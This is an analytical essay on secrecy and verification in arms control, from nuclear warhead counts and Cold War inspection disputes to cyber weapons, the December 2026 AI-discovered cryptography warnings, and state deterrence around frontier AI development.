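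Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Vladimir Putin complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. The United States then stopped sharing its own data, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and Korda can no longer rely on the treaty's declarations for their estimates. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, about 200 more than their estimate.

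### Better deterrence or more miscalculation?

In June 2026 SIPRI warned that nuclear-armed states were becoming more secretive just as the risks of miscalculation and escalation were rising. Korda, one of the two researchers behind its estimates, added that some of these states were losing diplomatic channels for managing crises, and that authoritarian leaders might not receive accurate information. The British government expects such secrecy to make war less likely. Both could be right, because a rival that overestimates an arsenal can be discouraged from attacking but also persuaded to build more weapons.

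There is little evidence that hiding warhead numbers deters better than publishing them. Nobody attacked Britain or France with nuclear weapons while they published their limits, so the absence of an attack since they stopped doesn't show that secrecy works better. Secrecy also leaves little uncertainty about the totals. *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026) cites independent estimates of about 290 French warheads and 225 British ones. A Russian planner whose estimate was off by a few dozen would still expect either country to inflict terrible damage.

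For the same reason, British and French secrecy is unlikely to set off a build-up in Russia, which has several times more warheads than the two combined. The danger is greater between the United States, Russia and China, where estimates influence how many weapons each country builds. The missile gap is the best-documented case of secrecy contributing to an arms race, but Khrushchev lied as well as hiding the facts, so the case doesn't show what secrecy alone would have done. A more recent American forecast also proved too high. In 2020 the United States predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear warheads, but by 2026 SIPRI had still seen no sign of it. New START was in force for most of that time but did not count those weapons.

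It is also hard to say whether secrecy leads to larger arsenals or results from them. Britain and France each stopped publishing figures when they announced a larger arsenal or a higher limit on its size, so governments may hide their numbers because they expect criticism for raising them. China began its expansion while New START was still in force, so the treaty's end cannot have caused it.

China's behavior over the next decade may help distinguish these motives. It is developing an early-warning system and could have as many ICBMs as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Once it can retaliate after any attack, it will no longer need to hide its total to protect its missiles. If it still publishes nothing, it will probably have another reason, such as avoiding pressure to accept limits.

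## Inspections refused between the wars and in the Cold War: the fear of being spied on

An inspector who counted China's missiles would also have learned where they were. Governments have raised the same objection to inspections of arms factories, airfields and nuclear test sites. Coe and Vaynman think this transparency-security trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare. On their account, a government may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide about the weapon in question. The doubt this creates is then an unwanted side effect, whereas for a government that practices deterrence by doubt, it is the purpose.

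### Transparent enough and secure enough

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arming state could build a new weapon and a monitoring state wants to prevent this. The monitoring state can respond with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own, all of which are costly. It can also offer the arming state more of whatever they are disputing as long as it does not arm. Each year the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail. If it refuses inspectors, the monitoring state must rely on its spies and satellites to detect a program. Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but they may also see things that would help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race.

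The results of Baliga and Sjöström's model depend on doubt about whether the small power is armed. In the model discussed here, by contrast, the monitoring state knows that its rival will try to arm without a deal. The arming state still keeps inspectors out, because admitting them would only weaken it in a conflict.

For a deal to work, inspections must reveal enough that the arming state expects to be caught if it cheats, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and use what its inspectors have learned.

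An example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can clash. Suppose the disputed issues are worth 1 a year and each year counts for 10% less than the one before, so holding all of them forever is worth 10. Without a deal the two sides fight, which destroys 2 and leaves the monitoring state with 6 and the arming state with 2. A weapons program costs 0.1 a year and succeeds one time in five. Success is worth 7 to the arming state.

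The monitoring state could get 6 by fighting, so it will offer at most 4. That value starts next year, so complying is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 today. Cheating that nobody could detect would be worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 4) − 0.1 = 4.04, so the deal would collapse. If the monitoring state catches the cheater before the program succeeds, the cheater gets only 2. Cheating is therefore no longer better than complying once the chance of detection reaches 31%.

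Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether the arming state was cheating, it would admit inspectors and the deal would hold, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. It would therefore risk nothing by agreeing, and both sides would avoid the conflict.

Now suppose inspectors catch half of all attempts but also learn things that would be useful in a war. If the two states fight, a small leak shifts 0.5 from the arming state to the monitoring state, and a large leak shifts 1.5.

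| Inspections that catch half of all attempts | Small leak | Large leak |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring state's payoff from breaking the deal | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Most it can leave to the arming state | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Arming state's value today from complying | 3.15 | 2.25 |
| From cheating in secret | 2.96 | 2.24 |
| From expelling the inspectors and arming | 2.60 | 2.60 |

With the small leak, complying is the arming state's best choice and the deal survives. With the large leak, the monitoring state must get so much from the deal to keep it from exploiting what it learns that the arming state would do better to expel the inspectors and arm. Less intrusive inspections don't help. If the leak shrinks in proportion to the chance of detection, the arming state does better than complying by expelling the inspectors when they catch more than 37% of attempts, and by cheating secretly when they catch fewer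 than 49%, so no detection rate prevents both.

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a leak can only hurt the inspected state. They argue, by the logic of unraveling, that a state with reassuring or impressive secrets would already have revealed them, so inspectors would find only what the state is better off hiding. A state that is keeping the agreement has as much reason to protect these secrets as one that is cheating, so refusing inspections does not prove guilt.

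### Britain, France and the bare cupboard

Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit their large warships but not their armies or air forces. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 did not provide for inspections because nobody thought they were needed. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another" before long, and a French delegate said it was difficult to lay a keel without the world knowing.

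Armies and air forces were harder to count. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Limiting them would have needed inspectors, and the Allies knew inspections could work because they had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. France insisted on similar inspections in any general agreement because otherwise it could not be sure Germany would remain weaker.

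Britain refused to accept inspections. In a 1932 memorandum the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared in particular that France would see that Britain could not honor the Treaty of Locarno, which committed it to defend France against a German attack. The United States similarly did not want Japan to examine its defenses in the Philippines.

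This is strong evidence that fear of exposure mattered, because British officials were explaining their reasons to each other and not to the public. But the case fits the model less neatly than Coe and Vaynman suggest. In the model, the inspecting state exploits what it learns, whereas Britain feared that France, a friendly state, would stop believing in its promise, and did not expect a French attack.

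### Three inspections a year or seven

Early in the Cold War, in 1951, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also disclose more American secrets. The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights as spying. The United States usually asked for more inspections than the Soviet Union did. According to Coe and Vaynman, it sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

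The dispute over a nuclear test ban came to center on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington would not accept any plan without on-site inspections, an American negotiator recalled in an oral history published by ADST (2016). In 1960, according to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States suggested 20. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Khrushchev often said three would be enough and any more would amount to spying. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew their offer, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

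A misunderstanding then made matters worse. After two informal conversations without an interpreter in 1962 with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, the Soviets believed that Washington would settle for two to four inspections, and in December Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept. Dean insisted that the figure had been eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviets would not go above three. That spring the American and British ambassadors reportedly suggested 30 inspections over seven years, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

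Three inspections a year would have come to 21 over the same period. It is hard to believe that nine more would have endangered the Soviet Union if 21 did not, so other causes must have contributed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical uncertainty, domestic pressure to resume testing and the wish to win over world opinion. Kennedy considered supporting a British plan in 1962 partly because he expected the Soviets to reject it and take the blame.

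One detail does support the view that Khrushchev feared spying. When he told the American envoy Averell Harriman in July 1963 that he would no longer allow any inspections, he said he would still accept "black boxes", according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. These were automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil that could only record tremors. The offer may have conceded little, because Kennedy had already told him that the two or three stations he proposed were far too few. Still, it fits a leader who objected more to foreign visitors than to the detection of nuclear tests.

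The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the two sides were willing to do without inspections. Underground testing continued. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments must want a deal before its verification matters, and that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the danger plain to the superpowers. The test-ban talks are consistent with this, since both leaders called for new arms control efforts as the crisis ended. But the talks also show that wanting a deal was not enough to settle the dispute over inspections.

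### When governments said yes

The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which did not expose its military forces elsewhere. It took almost three more decades to agree to inspections of missile sites at home.

The superpowers looked for limits they could check from a distance. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories either. The 1972 SALT I agreement involved no inspections. It limited missile launchers, such as silos and submarines, which the two sides could count by satellite, unlike the missiles themselves.

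Satellites, which Coe and Vaynman credit with making the difference, cannot be the whole explanation, because American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that analysts in the early 1960s could find Soviet rocket sites but struggled to tell military ones from civilian ones, because the space program used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s missiles were easier to tell from space rockets, since the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centers. The 1964 freeze would also have locked in the Soviets' inferior numbers, which gave them a simpler reason to reject it.

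The breakthrough on inspections came with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Their launchers could move at night without satellites detecting them, so each side needed inspectors. The United States at first demanded access "anytime, anywhere". As an agreement came closer, US officials realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. They nicknamed the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

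The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made the permitted SS-25 missile, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. Opening every canister that left the factory would have exposed the SS-25's secrets, so American engineers built an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, without revealing other technical details. This was an early example of partial disclosure, but it did not end the suspicion. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed.

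The Soviet view of secrecy had also changed. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, write that earlier leaders had feared military exposure, but they had also feared that openness would make their own citizens doubt the system's authority. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, head of the General Staff, objected that the Americans would see how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions were, "all that shame". The politicians overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that opposition to inspections had been mostly an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

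This is a reason not to take warnings about espionage at face value. Soviet officers had told their leaders for years that inspections threatened national security, but the leaders decided that inspections mainly threatened the officers themselves. The trade-off between transparency and security looked severe partly because the people describing it had their own reasons to exaggerate.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes others less sure how it will behave. In 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Moscow was trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity. Neither side trusted the other, but each could see some chance that a deal would work.

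Suppose a government gains 10 from a deal if its rival is honest. If the rival cheats, the government loses 20 without inspections but only 2 with them. Inspections also expose secrets, a loss of 3 whether or not the rival cheats. If the rival is 90% likely to cheat, the government loses 17 on average without inspections and 3.8 with them, so there is no agreement. At 50%, it loses 5 without inspections but gains 1 with them, and may take the risk. At 10%, it gains 7 without inspections and 5.8 with them, so a friendly rival needs little checking. If a friendly country becomes less predictable, Vaynman expects governments to hedge with a formal agreement and modest reporting.

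In her argument, uncertainty helps in a different way from deterrence by doubt, because the uncertainty is about a rival's intentions, not its weapons. The INF case does not show whether uncertainty produced the treaty, because Soviet leaders had really changed their minds about inspections, and a well-informed American government might have signed it too.

### Weapons that look civilian

Vaynman and Volpe extend the trade-off from states to technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. A deal needs more intrusive inspections if the uses look alike, and inspectors will see more that has nothing to do with the deal if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 kinds of weapons technology on both measures and compared the results with the record of negotiations.

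| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: limits checked by intelligence services or restricted visits |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Production of nuclear fuel: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite, cyber and drone technology: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

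Nuclear energy shows that similarity between civilian and military uses need not by itself prevent a deal. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors must go inside to check. But nuclear plants are usually isolated from other military activities, so an inspector learns little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but raised no wider military objection. They also recognized that inspections would show Moscow that they were not secretly building a bomb, which would make a Soviet attack less likely.

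The dead zone explains why three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets repeatedly asked for the American Space Shuttle, then still in development, to be counted as a weapon, and the Americans had no good way to prove it was not one. Inspections might have helped, but by then satellites served many parts of the armed forces and the economy. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that what inspections disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

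The classification is persuasive for space and nuclear technology, but its dead zone contains only five technologies. One of them, biotechnology, has a treaty, although that treaty has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe also class military and civilian aircraft as easy to tell apart, which fits the later Cold War better than the 1920s, when British officials saw only a "narrow line" between commercial and military aviation.

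Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from the outside, and access to their inner workings could expose many other capabilities. They therefore suggest that governments agree on how they use AI rather than which systems they may own. Their forecast assumes that nobody will devise a check on AI as narrow as the missile scanner.

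### Would a leak-proof check have been enough?

A sealed device or trusted third party that could report only whether a state was keeping an agreement would help to separate the fear of spying from reliance on doubt. A government that feared spying would accept such a check because it could prove its compliance without revealing anything else, while one that relied on doubt would refuse because the answer would end the doubt. Coe and Vaynman's reading of Iraq implies that Saddam would have accepted.

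Britain would probably have accepted too. The proposals it was discussing would have set upper limits on arms, and Britain had too few. A check that reported only that British forces were below the limit would have kept the shortage hidden, which would have met the Admiralty's objection that inspectors might see the size of its stocks.

Yet Britain also relied on uncertainty about its forces. It could tolerate low stocks only because other countries did not know about them, and France's faith in the Locarno guarantee depended on the same ignorance. If France had asked whether Britain had the forces to defend it, a truthful yes or no would have done all the damage ministers feared, so Britain would have refused even a check that kept every other detail secret. The test therefore reveals a government's motive only if the check settles the question that its rivals or friends are uncertain about.

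Khrushchev's case is also mixed. In July 1962 the departing American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, as a State Department *Editorial Note* records. Knowing where the missiles were would have helped the United States to destroy them, but it would also have shown how few there were. By then the small number was no longer a secret, because Washington had publicly dismissed the missile gap the previous October. A 1963 paper for the US arms control agency concluded that the Soviets were mainly worried about giving away targets. Fear of spying is therefore a better explanation than a wish to hide weakness, and Khrushchev's willingness to accept black boxes supports it.

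Strong states fear being spied on as well as weak ones. In the early 1990s, even after the discovery of a vast Soviet biological weapons program, the United States opposed routine inspections of Russian laboratories, chiefly to protect its own biodefense research. Since even the strongest country has opposed inspections to guard its secrets, other governments cannot treat refusal as a sign of weakness.

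## Cyber weapons and other capabilities that are lost once revealed

Governments that refused inspectors were mostly protecting details, such as where their missiles were or how low their stocks had fallen. But the owner of a secret capability can lose the whole advantage just by admitting that the capability exists.

### A weapon that cannot be shown

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but doesn't announce it in time to deter an attack. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a worse problem in real life. Kubrick's machine would still have worked after being announced, but some real capabilities, such as cyber weapons, can stop working once they are revealed.

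One example is the reported American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. The capability does not deter North Korea if Washington keeps it secret, and North Korea has little reason to believe Washington if it merely claims to have it. A demonstration would be convincing, but the North Koreans could then find and repair the weakness, and the United States would lose the capability.

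Secrecy can also make a weapon less useful to the state that owns it. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) cites the French army, which developed an early machine gun in the 1860s so secretly that it had few chances to learn how to use it. The gun made little difference in the war with Prussia that followed. Officials have the same problem today. Green and Long quote an American wargamer who called secret weapons "magic pixie dust" because even in classified war games, players must trust that the weapons exist and will work.

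### When it pays to reveal

Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". That leaves open which capabilities it would reveal and which it would conceal. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace or duplicate it, and if they doubt that the adversary could respond effectively.

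An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions work. Suppose a government has a secret way to disable a rival's radar that would be worth 100 in a war. If the chance of war is 10%, the secret is worth 10. Announcing it would bring political gains worth 4, such as a more cautious rival and more confident allies. If the rival would certainly fix the radar and the government has no other method, it would lose 10 to gain 4, so it stays silent. If the chance of a fix is only 30%, the expected loss falls to 3 and the government gains by announcing the secret. It also gains if the fix is certain but it has a second method worth 70% as much.

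Green and Long (2017) describe one capability that the United States concealed and one that it revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare program in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet military command, including command of nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were too bureaucratic to overhaul their communications quickly.

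### Hunting Soviet missile submarines

Green and Long's main test case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The missiles on Yankee-class submarines had a short range, so the submarines had to patrol fairly close to American coasts, where US submarines could trail them. *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* describes the war plan, in which the trailing submarine would try to sink its target as the target fired its first missile.

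US leaders kept their ability to track Soviet submarines secret because they feared the Soviets would build quieter ones. The Navy did not discuss the tracking in its highly classified planning papers until the late 1970s. But the Soviet Union had a source inside the US Navy from the late 1960s, and Green and Long report that after a spy ring revealed the tracking, the Soviets built quieter submarines. The United States took years to recover part of the ability it had lost.

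American officials later became more open about their aims. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war." The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred this intention from official American statements since 1970. In these statements, officials disclosed the target but did not explain how American submarines would find it.

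This pattern fits Green and Long's account. By 1985 spies had already told Moscow about the tracking, and longer-range missiles had let Soviet submarines retreat to protected waters near home, so American officials gave away less by talking. But other motives may also explain their openness. Lehman was trying to persuade Congress to pay for a much larger fleet, which gave the Navy a reason to advertise what its submarines could do.

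Submarines are the part of a nuclear arsenal most likely to survive an attack, so it matters whether they can still hide. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, finds that AI can improve the analysis of underwater sound, but only gradually, and that a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Decades is a long time to forecast while AI is advancing so quickly. An outsider working from public sources in the 1960s would also have underrated what the US Navy could do.

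### What a rival can copy

In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised a further danger, the spread of the technology. A rival that learns what a capability can do may develop a countermeasure that removes the owner's advantage, and may also copy the capability and use it against the owner or its allies.

The risk of copying can change the answer in the radar example. When the rival had a 30% chance of fixing its radar, speaking brought a gain of 4 and a loss of 3. If the risk of copying adds a loss of 2, silence is better again. Green and Long's account can treat this risk as another loss from revealing, but their two conditions then no longer determine the choice. Copying matters most when the hard part is knowing that something is possible, and less when a rival would still need factories and years of testing, as it would with a stealth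 aircraft.

James Holmes of the US Naval War College argues in *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) that a state can reduce both dangers by showing what its weapon does while hiding the technical details. For example, it might prove that its missile can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing how the missile finds them. He adds that appearances can mislead, since Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennas on deck and looked formidable, while American ships hid theirs inside the hull and looked weaker than they were.

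Stealth aircraft are the best example of this approach. Green and Long describe an alleged American campaign in the 1980s that fed false technical information to Soviet spies. The Soviets learned that stealth was real but did not learn enough to defeat it, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft. Deception alone does not explain this, because stealth was difficult to counter even for engineers who understood it.

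### Revealing in order to provoke

Green and Long treat a rival's response as a drawback of revealing a weapon, but Mahnken thinks provoking a response can be the purpose. A state might reveal a weapon so that its rival spends heavily on defenses, and might even show off a dead-end technology it has no plans to use. He would therefore ask how much effort a countermeasure would take, and how quickly the revealing state could make its next move. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* presents the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, which the Air Force showed to the public in November 1988, as successes of this kind. The claim is hard to test, because the Soviet Union collapsed three years later for reasons that had little to do with either aircraft.

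Other governments reveal weapons selectively too. China hid new weapons for years to avoid alarming other countries, but in 2015 it began to parade missiles built to strike ships and distant bases. Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in a 2018 speech, with animations. The US Air Force declassified the existence of satellites that watch other satellites, partly to discourage attacks on American spacecraft. That disclosure did little harm, since the satellites could work whether or not others knew of them.

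Mahnken also argues that a state with a record of hiding real weapons and then unveiling them may gain a reputation for having more, so its silence makes rivals cautious. A weak state cannot easily gain this reputation because it has no earlier surprises to point to. Mahnken further suggests hinting at capabilities that do not exist, but if such a bluff were exposed, it would damage the reputation that made silence useful.

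A crisis can give a state reason to reveal a secret capability, because the secret may soon lose its value or be needed at once. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu), a 2024 CSIS study, uses a formal model to identify three situations in which states do this. Revealing a capability can replace military action, lower the risk in a confrontation where each side is pushing the other toward war, or make up for weakness on the battlefield. The last case reverses the logic of unraveling, in which strong states disclose first. If a state reveals a secret weapon because its ordinary forces are losing, a rival that stays silent may simply be confident.

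Jensen and colleagues chose a model partly because most states conceal or exaggerate their power, which leaves the historical record incomplete. The case studies are incomplete for the same reason. They omit any capability that its owner never revealed and no spy exposed, so they probably make secrets look harder to keep than they are.

### Why cyber threats stay vague

Cyber weapons are an extreme case of the same dilemma. Many depend on a software flaw that the target has not noticed. Once the target or the software's maker learns of the flaw, a patch can close it, often within days. A government that threatened to shut down a rival's power grid through a specific flaw would be telling the rival what to repair. Both of Green and Long's conditions therefore count against a specific threat, unless the government has many other ways into the grid.

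Because a cyber weapon can stop working once it is revealed, governments tend to hint at general strength. They can set up a cyber command, publish its budget and say that they will answer attacks without naming a target or a method. Past operations also serve as evidence of what a state can do. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, lost its usefulness when software makers patched the flaws it used. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it. The operation still showed that someone could reach machinery inside a guarded nuclear plant, so whoever built it kept much of the reputation it had earned them.

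However, vague hints are easy to imitate. A state with weak cyber forces can also announce a cyber command and refuse to discuss its methods, and rivals may not be able to tell it from a strong state that does the same. This probably gives the weak state little protection, because rivals see only a general possibility of harm rather than a threat to anything in particular, and many governments run cyber operations against nuclear-armed states despite that possibility.

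### Hidden access to nuclear command

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue in their 2017 article *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that secrecy becomes more dangerous when the target is the network through which a government controls its nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence works best when each side understands what the other can do, but cyber operations work only if the victim is unaware of the attacker's capability. A state that has secretly broken into its rival's nuclear command knows that the rival is weaker than it looks, while the rival, unaware of the breach, bargains as if its deterrent were intact.

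Suppose two nuclear states are in a dispute over something worth 30 units to each, and a successful nuclear retaliation would do 100 units of damage to its victim. One state has secret access to the other's command network and is 80% sure it could block an order to retaliate. It is willing to attack because it expects to gain 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10. The other state doesn't know about the access and believes an attacker would get 30 − 100 = −70, so it expects its rival to back down and refuses to compromise. Both stand firm, although the threatened state would probably have settled if it had known about the access. The first state could correct the mistake by revealing its access, but its rival would then fix the vulnerability.

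The danger depends on how much the attacker trusts its access. At 60% confidence, the attacker expects to lose 10 and holds back. It breaks even at 70%. Few leaders should be that sure of a tool they cannot test on the real network and that a routine update might disable. CANOPY WING suggests that governments build such tools, but none is known to have decided a crisis, so the argument remains mostly theoretical.

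A state with hidden access to a rival's nuclear command network is practicing ordinary secrecy if the rival never suspects it. Vague boasts about cyber strength create ambiguity, because every nuclear government must wonder whether its own command network is safe. A worried government might add backup systems, which would make war less likely. It might also let local commanders launch weapons on their own authority, which would make an accident more likely. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore want states to improve each other's understanding of their nuclear deterrents. That is sensible advice for the two states together, but the state with secret access would have to give up that access.

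### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US government announced that AI had discovered security weaknesses but withheld what they were. In a joint statement published by the NSA, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. The statement also praised American AI models for solving previously unsolved problems in mathematics, which advertised general strength much as a cyber command does. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare."

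The agency also urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. In its guidance, it told them to remove several encryption methods, some widely used to protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency did not call any of these methods broken in the guidance, and that none had been approved for those networks.

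Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse expected the threat to remain a matter for governments rather than criminals.

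On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

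This choice differs from keeping a military secret because the holders want defenders on the other side to respond. A company can patch a program in days, but replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years. Announcing that a weakness exists gives defenders a reason to start, and withholding the method keeps it from attackers in the meantime. Green and Long's first condition also favors an announcement, because two companies found the weaknesses independently and others may find them too.

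Outsiders cannot check the announcement. Whitehouse vouched for it, but his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner. The US government already wanted a faster migration, and President Trump had signed an order for one in June. The companies' plans are better evidence. Both have moved the migration of their systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they would be unlikely to rush into that expense if they did not believe the weakness was real.

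The missing details led to speculation. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts piecing together hints. One of them, Filippo Valsorda, inferred from the NSA's list of methods that the secret might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curve encryption, a common type, without a quantum computer. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that online speculation went much further, to fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian worries that panic will push organizations into a hurried change that brings down important systems.

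More specific guidance would have calmed some of these fears, but it would also have shown attackers where to look. If Valsorda's inference is right, the guidance already revealed part of the secret. The danger of copying is severe here because a rival needs no factory to exploit a mathematical weakness, and a strong AI model may need only to be told which algorithm to attack.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew. The agency both breaks and protects codes, so a weakness in encryption that foreign governments use gives it a clandestine capability, and a public warning could lead those governments to change their encryption too. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws that the government finds. Soghoian thinks that the process favors secrecy and probably does not cover weaknesses in the mathematics. In 2014 the NSA denied a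 report that it had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption program, and had exploited it for two years.

The NSA would say nothing now whether it had found the new weaknesses years ago or missed them. If it admitted missing them, foreign governments would learn that their older messages were safer than they feared. If it admitted knowing about them, those governments would assume it had read the messages and would look for what else it had broken.

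## Governments and frontier AI: hiding strength, hiding weakness or accepting checks

When the US government announced that AI had found weaknesses in encryption, it advertised the strength of American models but withheld the details. It could also let rivals know that its overall AI strength is great without revealing how great. In Iraq and in Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt protected weak states because they could pass for strong ones. With frontier AI, the leader may have more reason than weaker states to hide its strength, because a state that seems close to overwhelming superiority gives its rivals a reason to stop it while they still can.

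### Why a leader might understate its progress

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe this threat in the most detail in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger them all, so rivals would sabotage any project that came close. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals might start by spying, then tamper with training or hack a data center's cooling system, and finally fire missiles at it. Building a data center deep underground to protect it could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

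If rivals attack whoever seems close to superintelligence, a leader gains by understating its progress, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Arnold imagines China releasing false information to make the United States think China is further behind than it is, and considers this rational for China even though it would make the standoff less stable. A leader could get some of the same protection without deception by keeping quiet and refusing inspectors.

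Suppose a rival would lose 100 if another state reached superintelligence alone. Sabotage would always stop the project, but the rival would lose 20 to retaliation. The rival would therefore attack if it thought the project had more than a 20% chance of being about to succeed, so a state that proved it was about to succeed would provoke an attack. If one in ten states that disclose nothing is about to succeed, and the rival can't tell which, it puts the chance at 10% for each and attacks none of them.

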